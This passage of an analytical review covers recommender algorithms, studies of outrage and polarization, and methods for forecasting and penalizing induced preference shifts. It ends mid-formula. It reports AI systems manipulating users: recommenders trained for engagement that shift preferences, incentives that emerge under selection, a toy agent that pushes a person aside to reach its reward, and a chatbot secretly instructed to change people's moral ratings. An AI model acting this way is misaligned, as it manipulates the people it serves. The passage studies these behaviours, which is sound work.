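Even a very long experiment of this type would miss some effects. Suppose an algorithm makes people more hostile in two ways. It shows each user hostile posts, which raises that user's hostility by 1 point. It also rewards hostile writing, so politicians, journalists and friends adopt a harsher tone, which raises everyone's hostility by another 5 points, including people who don't use the platform. An experiment then switches the algorithm off for a random group:

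people who keep the algorithm: 1 + 5 = 6

people who lose the algorithm: 0 + 5 = 5

measured effect: 6 − 5 = 1

The measured effect would be 1 point whether the shared effect was 5 points, 50 points or zero, because both groups live in the same society. Randomization makes the groups alike in everything except their own feeds, so comparing them gives a fair estimate of the individual effect but leaves out any influence that reaches both groups equally.

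The Facebook experiments were too small to disturb the shared environment. Nyhan and colleagues altered the feeds of about half of their 23,377 participants, or about one in 20,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users. The participants' friends went on posting as before. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* has the same limitation. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that its design does not include "general equilibrium" effects, such as an algorithm changing what people write.

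Cunningham tries to estimate how much the experiments might have missed. He takes into account that they changed one person's feed but not those of friends and family, lasted about six weeks before the average survey, and came after Facebook had already reduced partisan content. His rough guess is that the total effect of social media on polarization is 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure. If the true individual effect were at the limit of 0.03 standard deviations, the total could be as high as:

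0.03 × 20 = 0.6 standard deviations

Affective polarization in the US has grown by about 1.1 standard deviations since 1978, so this would be a little over half of the growth. Cunningham also says the experiments are consistent with social media having caused all of it, but that would require a multiplier of about 37. The multiplier is judged rather than measured, and the individual effect could equally be zero.

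Researchers can detect a shared effect by randomizing whole groups, as Music Lab did with its eight separate worlds. If they had shown download counts to random individuals in a single market, they could have measured how the counts affected those people's choices, but not seen that the same set of songs could produce different hits. A platform could similarly assign different algorithms to whole cities, but there are far fewer cities than people, and residents of different cities read the same news and talk to each other.

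If a change reaches everyone at once, researchers have to compare the periods before and after it. Meta, for example, applied its emergency changes to Facebook's standard feed just as the country was voting, so Bagchi and colleagues couldn't fully separate the effect of the changes from that of the election.

Comparisons between countries and social groups are another substitute for experiments. Cunningham cites several as reasons to doubt that social media is the main cause of American polarization. Polarization was rising long before social media existed, other countries with similar technology show no consistent increase, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the Americans least likely to be online. These comparisons are less reliable than an experiment because countries and age groups differ in many ways. They also require some groups to have had less exposure than others, so they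 would be of little use if one system influenced everyone equally.

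## Moral outrage on Twitter: what likes reinforce and what users say they want

The hypothetical algorithm in the previous section made a whole society more hostile by rewarding hostile writing, and experiments on individual feeds could not detect the change. Research on Twitter, which became X in 2023, has tested parts of that process. This research is about moral outrage, so it comes closer to moral values than studies of songs or policy opinions do. But much of it measures what people write, and people can write angrier posts without changing their minds about what is wrong.

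### How likes reinforce outrage

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) needed an automatic way to detect outrage in millions of tweets for their paper *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They counted a tweet as outraged if its author seemed to be reacting to a violation of their personal morals, felt something like anger, disgust or contempt, and wanted to blame or punish someone. Annotators applied this definition to 26,000 tweets about five public controversies, and the researchers trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier matched the annotators' labels 75 percent of the time, so it is better suited to tracking changes than to judging single tweets.

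The researchers then collected the tweet histories of 7,331 users, 12.7 million tweets in all. Half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court in 2018. The other half, who were less political, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane in 2017.

In both groups, users who received more likes and shares for outraged tweets on one day posted more outrage the next. The analysis adjusted for how much they tweeted, how many followers they had, their outrage over the past week and the feedback on their other tweets. When feedback for outrage doubled, outrage the next day was 2 to 3 percent higher. For negative tweets in general, the link was weaker among the political users and absent among the others.

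Brady and colleagues point out that a small daily effect can add up, especially for people with large followings. Their data also give reasons to expect the increase to level off. The effect was weaker for users with longer histories on Twitter, and outrage increased after feedback that was better than the previous week's average. If people respond to feedback that exceeds their expectations, the response should fade as those expectations rise. Likes would then raise a user's outrage to a new level and hold it there.

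News could explain part of the pattern. A scandal can bring an angry user many likes one day and give them more to be angry about the next. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, found that offline events drove all the major shifts in hostility on Twitter during the 2020 US election year. Brady and colleagues' results held up when they allowed for unusual days. That should account for news that affects everyone, but it may not account for news that matters only to some users' circles.

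Two experiments with 120 participants each avoid this problem. Participants joined a simulated Twitter network and scrolled through 12 tweets, nine of which expressed outrage for some participants and none for the rest. Everyone then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to earn as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes.

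On their first choice, before receiving any likes, people who had seen the outraged network chose outrage at odds of almost five to one, while those who had seen the neutral network chose the neutral tweet at odds of 1.7 to one. Both groups then learned from the likes, and their odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10 percent per choice in the neutral network and 4 percent in the outraged one, where participants already knew what its members approved of. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes in the neutral network, and people there learned to choose them instead.

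On Twitter itself, users with politically extreme networks also posted more outrage, even after adjusting for their own politics, and responded less to likes. But angrier people may have chosen more extreme networks.

The experiments are good evidence that people learn which tone earns approval, but they do not show that anyone became angrier. The participants' task was to collect likes, and Brady and colleagues limit their conclusions to the expression of outrage. The studies also did not measure the effect of Twitter's ranking, which could strengthen the reinforcement because a recommender determines how many people see a post and can therefore like it.

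### Readers overestimate how angry authors are

People learn what is normal in a network from what they see there, and they may misread what they see. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues messaged people within 15 minutes after they tweeted about US politics and asked how outraged they had felt while writing. Other people then read the tweets and estimated the writers' outrage. In three studies, the readers' estimates were about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale than the writers' reports. Readers who used social media more to follow politics overestimated outrage somewhat more. Readers did not overestimate happiness.

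Readers saw more anger in the tweets than the users who wrote them reported. Those users may have exaggerated their anger in the tweets or played it down when a researcher asked, or the readers may have read too much into the tweets. Brady and colleagues could not fully separate these explanations, but how much readers used social media for politics predicted the gap, while several characteristics of the users who wrote the tweets did not.

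Next, the researchers built two feeds from these tweets. The people who wrote the tweets had reported the same level of outrage in both feeds, but one feed contained the tweets whose outrage readers had most overestimated. People who saw that feed rated the network's outrage at 5.82, compared with 3.53 for the other feed. Much of this difference follows from how the researchers chose the tweets. A more informative comparison is with the ratings people gave the same tweets one at a time, which averaged only 5.30. People apparently give the angriest tweets more weight when they judge a group.

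In a further experiment with 1,200 people, those who saw the angrier-looking feed thought outrage was more socially acceptable in that network. They also thought its members felt much colder toward the other party, at 16 degrees on a feeling thermometer compared with 48 in the other group. Carriere (2026), in *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, found that a processing error had duplicated some observations in the first three studies. The results held in a corrected analysis of the same data, but they were not tested on new people.

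If people post more outrage because they think it is normal, their posts make it look even more normal. This self-confirming pattern of expression could continue while most of them privately felt much calmer. Psychologists call this kind of shared mistake pluralistic ignorance. Asking people privately, as the researchers did with the posts' authors, can expose it. The experiments did not test whether participants went on to express more outrage.

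### Do moral judgments change too?

Music Lab showed that download counts alone can change which songs people try. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried something similar with moral verdicts. Their 2,159 participants read dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Participants gave a verdict and said how confident they were. Some then saw what share of forum users agreed with them, with no arguments for either side, and everyone answered again.

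After seeing the split, participants changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9 percent of cases, compared with 5.3 percent in the control group. When their confidence had room to rise, it rose in 25.9 percent of cases, compared with 8.6 percent in the control group.

Other people's verdicts can change moral judgments as well as moral language, at least for a few minutes. This is often reasonable, because when many people disagree with someone, that person may have missed something. But the participants saw a full count of verdicts, while users of a ranked feed see only a selection. If that selection overstates how many people condemn something, users who adjust their judgments in the same way could be misled.

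Some participants also saw how certain each side was. Those in the minority were less likely to waver when their own side was at least as certain as the majority. Chen and colleagues note that this could help a minority resist pressure, but could also keep people from correcting a mistaken judgment.

The evidence that such changes last is weaker. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues had 53 people rate the immorality of acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed some of these acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, and two weeks later it was 6.81. When it argued for strictness, which only 26 participants experienced, the average rose from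 3.19 to 4.44, and two weeks later it was 4.67. Ratings stayed roughly the same for acts discussed with a neutral chatbot.

The chatbot pushed each rating toward the middle of the scale unless it was already exactly at the midpoint. Extreme answers tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. Their claim that participants did not notice the influence is less secure because it relies on the two chatbots receiving similar ratings for likability and persuasiveness. Judgments about punishment also did not change consistently, so calling the result a change in "moral values" may be an overstatement.

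*Motivation, Attention, and Visual Platform Design* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which emotional moral framing increased both liberals' and conservatives' moral conviction about political issues for at least two weeks.

None of these experiments used a recommender, and the earlier experiment that reranked hostile posts on X measured feelings toward a political party, not moral judgments. A feed controls how many verdicts, arguments and moral frames a person sees, so it could plausibly change moral judgments in the same ways, though this is an inference from separate findings.

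### The tweets people engage with and the tweets they want

Twitter's ranking favoured angry posts. In February 2023, for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest from accounts that user followed. Users rated all of their tweets in random order. The table shows how the engagement-based feed differed from the newest-first one.

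| Users' ratings | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's own anger after political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the other political side in the tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings toward the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

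Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking, so by the standard of revealed preference, it was serving them well. But when asked, users said they wanted the political tweets it selected less than the ones they would have seen in the newest-first feed.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted. For each tweet, they had asked the user whether they wanted to see tweets like it, with yes, no and indifferent as the possible answers. They sorted each user's roughly 20 tweets by answer and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement-based feed.

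But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so users apparently objected to hostility mainly when it was aimed at their own side. By contrast, an earlier Facebook study by Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preference showed people less content from their own racial or religious group. On reflection, people may reject racial favouritism but still endorse political favouritism. Ranking by stated preference therefore gives people more of what they endorse, even when that is unfair to others.

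This part of the study was exploratory. The pool of tweets to rank was small, and the engagement algorithm had selected half of them, so it may have contained little civil content from the other side to promote. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the share of content from the user's own side did not increase.

### When arguing counts as interest

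In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's ranking with users' values rather than with their ratings of particular posts. They asked 715 Americans about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and rule conformity, and used a language model to identify the same values in posts. They correlated each person's values with the values in different sets of posts. A correlation of 1 means the same order of importance, and −1 means the opposite order.

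Posts from the accounts people followed correlated moderately with their values, at 0.30 on average. For the values that the ranking amplified, the correlation was −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, though a replication found a slightly positive correlation for Republicans.

Likes and reposts did not explain the mismatch, because they fitted people's values fairly well in both parties. Replies fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), perhaps because people often reply in order to object. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If we treat all other engagement as likes, the share of the total weight that comes from replies is:

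(6.8 × 27) / (6.8 × 27 + 93.2) ≈ 0.66

A ranking with these weights could learn mostly from people's arguments. If someone replied to condemn a post, the system would treat the reply as a sign of interest and show them more posts like it. Each further reply would reinforce the error. Epstein and colleagues propose this as an explanation and say it still needs a causal test. The evidence for it is thin, since they analysed 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and at a reply rate of 6.8 percent only about 65 of those would be replies.

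### A check that can disappear

Nora's taste, her choices and the system's predictions all agreed, but what Twitter users engaged with did not match what they said they wanted, so the pattern on Twitter was not yet coherent. Users, operators and outside researchers can notice this kind of mismatch without first deciding which values are correct.

A mismatch between what users engage with and what they say they want is a reason to investigate, although it doesn't show which is the better guide to their preferences. Some users may really enjoy political fights and give a more respectable answer in a survey. If the drift were fully coherent, behavior and survey answers would shift together, and there would be no mismatch to prompt an investigation.

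It is useful only as long as people's stated preferences don't adapt to the feed. Suppose that angry political posts make up 40 percent of a user's feed and she says she wants 15 percent, a gap of 25 percentage points. A year later, the gap could have shrunk in two ways:

the feed changed: 20 − 15 = 5

the user changed: 40 − 35 = 5

An operator who tracks only the gap would record the same improvement in both cases. Keeping the user's original answer would make it possible to tell the cases apart, but it wouldn't show whether that answer was the better one.

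Milli and colleagues surveyed users at only one point in time, so their data can't show whether stated preferences follow engagement. They plausibly could, since people who overestimate how normal outrage is may come to accept it, and Chen and colleagues' participants adjusted their moral judgments after seeing only a count. Even the match between people's values and the accounts they follow isn't independent evidence of what they wanted before the algorithm, because the X feed experiment found that the algorithm influences whom people follow.

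Any such adjustment is probably slow or incomplete. Twitter introduced an algorithmic feed in 2016, and seven years later users still rated the political tweets it chose for them lower than those in the newest-first feed. The gap may have been wider in 2016, but nobody seems to have asked the same users the same question then.

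## Estimating and penalizing preference shifts before deployment

The studies described so far looked for preference shifts after people had already used a recommender. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose that operators forecast the shifts before releasing a new recommender and train it to avoid those that look suspicious. They tested the proposal on simulated users.

Their main worry is recommenders trained for long-term engagement. A myopic policy, which maximizes only the immediate response, gains nothing from changing a user, because the benefit would come later. A policy trained to maximize total engagement over many steps can gain from it, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. More content may suit them, or people who hold them may respond more strongly. If moving users toward those preferences raises the total, training can produce a system that does so, even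 though nobody intended it.

### Inferring preferences from choices

The method starts from records of the slates (lists of items) that past recommenders displayed and the item the user chose from each. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, it represents users' preferences and items as vectors, and an item's value to a user is the inner product of the item's vector and the user's preference vector.

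Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues assume a rule that connects them to choices:

P(user chooses x) is proportional to (share of x in the slate) × e^(β × value of x)

The number β determines how consistently the user picks the items she values most. If β is zero, she picks at random from the slate.

Suppose a viewer picks comedies 80 percent of the time. If half the items on her slates are comedies, the rule implies that she prefers comedies. If 80 percent are comedies, the same choices imply no preference. The method therefore requires the slates as well as the choices, and outside researchers seldom have both.

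Carroll and colleagues then train a neural network on these records:

1. From a user's slates and choices so far, the network calculates a probability distribution over her current preferences.
2. The choice rule combines this distribution with the next slate to predict her next choice.
3. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the choice she actually made.

Training never uses the true preferences. It only finds preferences that would explain the choices if the rule is correct.

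To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the operator simulates the same users under it. At each step, the recommender produces a slate, the network and the choice rule simulate the user's choice, and both the slate and the choice go into the user's history. Averaging many runs gives a forecast of how preferences would move. The operator can repeat the procedure with another recommender and compare the two forecasts. In Nora's case, this would estimate both the 80 and the 65.

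### Safe shifts and the penalized objective

A forecast doesn't show whether a shift is bad. Carroll and colleagues pick a few changes they regard as unproblematic, which they call safe shifts, and measure how far a recommender departs from them. They do this without trying to define bad shifts.

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines. The first is the user's initial preferences, so that any change counts as a departure, a proposal they call very crude. The second is natural preference shifts, which would ideally be the changes a person would go through if she knew about all the available content and could choose freely from it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they substitute the shifts that occur under random recommendations.

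For either baseline, they calculate the departure D from the items the user chooses:

D = Σ (value under her actual preferences − value under the safe preferences)

A user might start out watching documentaries and end up watching only comedies. If a comedy is worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth 0.1 at the start, each one she watches adds 0.8 to the shift from her initial preferences. A recommender does well on this measure if people would also have liked what they choose had it not influenced their preferences.

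Carroll and colleagues call D a distance, but it compares the two sets of preferences only through the chosen items. It can be zero even when preferences have changed, if the items suit the old and new preferences equally well. It can also be negative.

The penalized objective is engagement minus a multiple of each departure. Both departures already contain engagement, so the expression simplifies to three terms:

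objective = Σ (value under current preferences + w₁ × value under initial preferences + w₂ × value under natural preferences)

The first term is ordinary engagement. The second rewards choices the user would have valued at the start, and the third rewards choices she would have valued after spending the same time with random recommendations. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much the two baselines count, and Carroll and colleagues set both to 1. They describe the combination as a way of hedging their bets about how to value preference change.

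### A simulation in which manipulation pays

In the simulation, preferences and content are directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it ranges from −1 to 1, as in Dean and Morgenstern's model. Users' preferences start near 130 degrees, and the available content is spread evenly around the circle. Users expect future slates to resemble the most common items on the current one, and their preferences drift toward ones that such slates would satisfy.

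How consistently users choose, measured by β, depends on where they are on the circle. β has a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 at 270 degrees. Consistent users are easier to serve, so both peaks attract users. With random recommendations, users drift from 130 degrees toward 80. A recommender can get more engagement by moving them the other way, to 270.

A single step late in a run shows what the penalty does. Suppose the user's preferences began at 130 degrees and random recommendations would have moved them to 80 by now. The table compares three places they might be instead. In each case, the user chooses content that exactly matches her current preferences.

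| User and content at | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270° | 1.00 | −0.77 | −0.98 | −0.75 |
| 130° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 2.64 |
| 105° | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 2.81 |

Engagement alone gives all three the same score. The penalized objective ranks 270 last by far, but it ranks 105 above 130. If the user stayed at 130, the highest total any content could reach would be about 2.75. The penalty therefore removes the incentive for the large shift, but it still slightly rewards moving her to a point between the two baselines.

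Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 records of simulated users, each 10 steps long, and used 7,500 of them to train the network. They then compared myopic and long-horizon recommenders, with and without the penalty. In the first set of experiments, they trained and scored the recommenders on the simulated users themselves instead of the learned network. The table gives totals per run, averaged over 1,000 runs.

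| | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Value under initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Value under natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement (7.49) and the lowest sum (6.33). Users valued the items they chose, but on average they would have been indifferent to those items before using the recommender and would have disliked them after random recommendations. With the penalty, the sum rose to 16.05 and engagement fell to 5.28.

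The departure from initial preferences also fell sharply:

without the penalty: 7.49 − (−0.08) = 7.57

with the penalty: 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93

The negative figure means users' choices suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. The penalized recommender seems to have kept serving content close to users' initial preferences while their tastes drifted a little.

The loss of engagement is about 30 percent, although Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight, and the penalized long-horizon recommender has the lowest engagement of the four. A commercial operator might well refuse to accept that loss.

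They treat the sum as a better proxy for true value than any of its parts. But the penalized recommenders were trained to maximize that same sum, so a higher sum mainly shows that the training worked. Their charts of where users ended up are somewhat more informative. The unpenalized long-horizon recommender concentrated users in one small region far from where they began, while the penalized one left them closer to both baselines.

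The simulation can't show how often real recommenders shift users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it so that a long-horizon system would gain by shifting preferences, and that this won't be true in every real setting.

### How much survives with a learned user model

No operator knows people's true preferences or the rules by which those preferences change. Carroll and colleagues therefore repeated the long-horizon experiments with the learned network, using it to train the recommenders, to score them, or both. The table gives the sum of the three terms for each case.

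| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true users, true score | 6.33 | 16.05 |
| Trained on true users, estimated score | 8.91 | 14.87 |
| Trained on learned model, true score | 3.36 | 15.52 |
| Trained on learned model, estimated score | 7.17 | 15.15 |

Training the penalized recommender on the learned model instead of the true users preserved most of the benefit, reducing its true score by only about 3 percent.

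Before deployment, an operator would have only the estimated scores, which are less reassuring. They are roughly right for the penalized recommenders but much too high for the unpenalized ones. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the learned model, the estimated score was more than double the true score. The estimated value of its users' choices under natural preferences was +1.48, but the true value was −1.83, so an operator who rejected only recommenders with a negative estimate would have approved it.

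Carroll and colleagues emphasize that the estimates preserve the ranking. This is true of the most important comparison, since both penalized recommenders still score much better than both unpenalized ones. The two penalized recommenders swap places, but their scores are close. The estimates are therefore good enough to choose between very different recommenders, but not to decide whether a given one is safe.

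The errors probably arose because the unpenalized recommenders moved users to parts of the circle where the network had little data. Carroll and colleagues warn that forecasts can be less accurate when a new recommender differs greatly from the old ones. Their data were also unusually well suited to estimating natural shifts, because half came from a recommender that showed the same even spread of content as the random baseline 80 percent of the time. They hope real platforms will have data from many different recommenders, but few platforms are likely to have this much near-random data.

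The choice rule is another weak point. Take the viewer who picks comedies 80 percent of the time from an evenly mixed slate, so that her odds are four to one. The rule then requires:

β × (value of comedies − value of other items) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The difference in value is 1.39 if β is 1, but only 0.35 if β is 4. Her choices are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether she has a strong preference but chooses erratically, or has a weak preference but chooses consistently. If her choices later become more predictable, either her preference or her consistency may have changed.

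In the main experiments, Carroll and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the method the correct values of β. They also tried incorrect values, and the estimates were still close to the best achievable with full knowledge of how preferences change. Poor predictions of choices usually meant that the rule was wrong, so an operator could use them to improve it. But this check fails when two rules predict the same choices, as in the example. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can fit the same choices, but did not find this to be a problem in their experiments.

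They also argue that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable, and that earlier work assumed far more, namely the whole process by which preferences change. An operator could do without the rule by forecasting only behaviour, but would then lose the distinction between what people choose and what they prefer.

### Removing the incentive to shift preferences

Other researchers have tried to build recommenders that gain nothing from changing people's preferences. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say a learning system has an incentive to do something if doing it would improve the system's performance. They call the incentive hidden if the training method does not lead the system to act on it. Myopic training hides the incentive to shift preferences because a shift improves performance only later.

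Krueger and colleagues found that this protection is easily lost. In one of their tests, a system repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. A system that ignores the future should never cooperate, and ordinary myopic systems almost never did.

The researchers then trained many such systems side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of the systems began to cooperate. Each one still learned only from its immediate reward, but the selection process rewarded long-term effects, because systems that had cooperated earlier were collecting the benefits when the researchers compared scores.

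The same selection process had a similar effect in a simulated news service, where users were assumed to become more interested in whatever topic they saw. Selection made the recommenders more accurate sooner and shifted users' interests faster and further. A company that runs several myopic recommenders for months and keeps the one with the most engagement may be doing something similar by hand.

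As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the systems among several copies of the environment, so that no system would benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Even without such selection, a myopic recommender can shift preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, it pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon recommender, but less strongly. Jiang and colleagues' Oracle was also myopic, and it still sped up the drift by serving what users already liked.

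Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more general solution. They illustrate it with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent learns to push the person into the river and take the short path.

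Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person were still on the path, whatever the agent does. Pushing the person in then earns the agent no extra reward, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent can still use the short path.

For a recommender, the equivalent is to calculate the reward from the preferences users would have had under some default, so that changes caused by the recommendations don't count toward it. Farquhar and colleagues try three defaults: preferences after random recommendations, preferences that follow a simple rule of natural change, and the initial preferences.

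Carroll and colleagues' objective also includes two of these defaults. The main difference is that it keeps ordinary engagement as a third term, which still rewards a recommender for making users easier to please. In the circle example, the objective rewards moving the user from 130 to 105 degrees only because of this term.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their approach in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. All three versions slowed the drift by similar amounts without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. An accurate recommender kept showing users the same topics, which strengthened their interest in those topics whether or not the recommender gained by it.

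Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only if preferences are stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically when influences come from many directions. The X feed experiment gives some reason to doubt this, at least for opinions about current events. The argument would also be weaker in a society where most influences came from one system, or from several systems trained on the same judgments.

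### What the baselines protect

Penalties and path-specific objectives both need a default, and neither random recommendations nor initial preferences are neutral.

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, random recommendations moved users from 130 degrees toward 80 because the researchers had made choices more consistent at 80. That consistency has little to do with what an informed person would freely choose. Random recommendations also caused some drift in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, and Hązła and colleagues proved that random messages can split a population in two.

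On a real platform, the effect of random recommendations would also depend on the catalogue. If 70 percent of a site's videos are about gaming, about 70 percent of a random feed will be too. Creators may have made so many gaming videos because an earlier recommender promoted them, and the "natural" baseline would then include that recommender's influence. This problem did not arise in the simulation, where the catalogue was evenly spread.

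Carroll and colleagues present random recommendations only as an approximation, with the advantage that the recommender no longer selects what people see. They also say that a large departure from a safe shift is a reason to investigate. That is convincing when an analyst is reading a report on a new recommender, but less so when the training objective penalizes the departure, because the penalty then applies before anyone has investigated.

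Judging recommendations by users' initial preferences has a different weakness, because it treats all change as suspect. Suppose a listener who disliked opera comes to love it after a well-chosen series of recommendations. Her choices now score low under her initial preferences, as they would if the service had got her hooked on something worthless. Krueger and colleagues warn against giving systems an incentive to preserve people's preferences, since good arguments and evidence can also change them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) objects to equating manipulation with any significant change in preferences, and notes that judging whether a change was harmful requires a debate about values.

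Carroll and colleagues agree that a recommender should not try to keep people the same. They accept that their method will penalize some harmless recommenders, and they add the second baseline partly to allow for natural change. But it would probably not help in the opera case. A random feed would seldom contain the right series of recordings, so the listener would probably still dislike opera under both baselines.

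Like Dean and Morgenstern's method, a penalty based on initial preferences would also protect tastes that an earlier recommender had induced, and would work against a later recommender that reversed them. For example, if an operator had begun measuring X users' preferences in the summer of 2023, many of those users would already have used the algorithmic feed for years.

Carroll and colleagues' data comes from users whom past recommenders have already influenced, so they train a second network to infer a user's preferences at the start of the record from her later choices. A third network then simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. These reconstructions were somewhat less accurate than the ordinary forecasts. They also can't recover preferences from before the platform's records begin, and most people arrive with preferences that other platforms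 have helped to form.

Neither baseline is a fully independent standard. Initial preferences are independent of the new recommender, but not of the ones before it. Natural preferences depend on the catalogue and on how people happen to respond to it. Comparison with either baseline can reveal that a recommender is shifting people's preferences in an unusual way. But if people had already drifted to a mistaken outlook before the measurements began, keeping them there would count as safe under either baseline.

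### Benchmarks and data from real platforms

*Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) presents a benchmark that compares recommendation algorithms on two measures, Manipulation Score and Preference Shift. The benchmark calculates users' initial preferences, collects training data, lets each algorithm train and interact with users, and then computes both measures. The tests used synthetic and real-world datasets. Recorded data can't show how people would respond to a new recommender, so even the tests on real-world data presumably relied on simulated user responses.

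In the benchmark, a higher click rate did not necessarily mean that an algorithm understood users' initial preferences better. Some algorithms got more clicks by prompting users to choose items they had not initially favoured. The training data strongly affected how manipulative an algorithm appeared, especially for the more powerful algorithms. Because this benchmark also uses initial preferences as its reference point, a user's discovery of opera could count against the recommender.

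Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for evidence of changing influence in real data, about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. He used a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, developed by Rakova and Chowdhury, which is meant to capture how much effort it takes users to signal that their preferences have changed. For each category of book, such as thrillers, it first calculates a user's revealed preference in each period:

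revealed preference = Σ (relevance of the book to the category × rating)

A user changes preference when this figure goes from well above its usual range to well below it. The Barrier-to-Exit is the total revealed preference the user accumulates between those two points. A reader who keeps rating thrillers for a long time before dropping them therefore has a high barrier.

After adjusting for how many books people rated, Rystrøm found that the barrier rose by 1.8 percent a year, or about 43 percent over the two decades. He concludes that it became harder for these users to change their preferences, but says the result is no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

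The evidence has several limitations. The measure covers only people who rated many books and changed preference, about 50,000 of some 15 million users. Amazon's recommender probably relies much less on ratings than on purchases and browsing. The early years have few observations, so each of those observations has a large influence on the trend. The formula also adds up stars, so five one-star thrillers count as much as one five-star thriller. This means it partly measures how much people read in a category, whether or not they liked the books.

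More importantly, the study has no comparison group. Amazon's recommender, its customers and the range of books on sale all changed over those twenty years, and the data can't separate their effects. Judged by the first of the five questions, the study shows a trend but not an induced shift. It also doesn't test Carroll and colleagues' method, which requires data on the slates that users saw.

Even data that include what people saw may not be enough to estimate preference shifts. The news audit in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* had data on users' stated interests, exposure and clicks, but not on when the stated interests changed, so it can't show whether those interests later shifted to match what users clicked.

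Carroll and colleagues suggest that accurate forecasts of behaviour would give some confidence in the rest of the method. An operator could test the forecasts in a randomized trial by training the network on users who kept the old recommender, forecasting the choices of users assigned to the new one, and comparing the forecasts with what those users chose. The trial would not show whether the network had inferred users' hidden preferences correctly, since different preferences can produce the same choices. To check that, the operator would also have to ask users, before and after the trial, what they want.

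## Which preferences should count when the system can change them

Neither of the baselines in the previous section is a neutral standard for judging changes in preference. In their 2024 paper *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences an AI system should serve when it can change them. They find that each rule either permits influence that seems wrong or leaves the system unable to do much. They assume the system already has accurate information about what people want and how their wants change, so better measurement would not solve the problem.

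### A decision problem in which the judge can change

Researchers usually model a system that acts over many steps as a Markov decision process. The process consists of situations, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function that scores every step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total score.

A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) lets the person who does the scoring change along the way. It has five parts:

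M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

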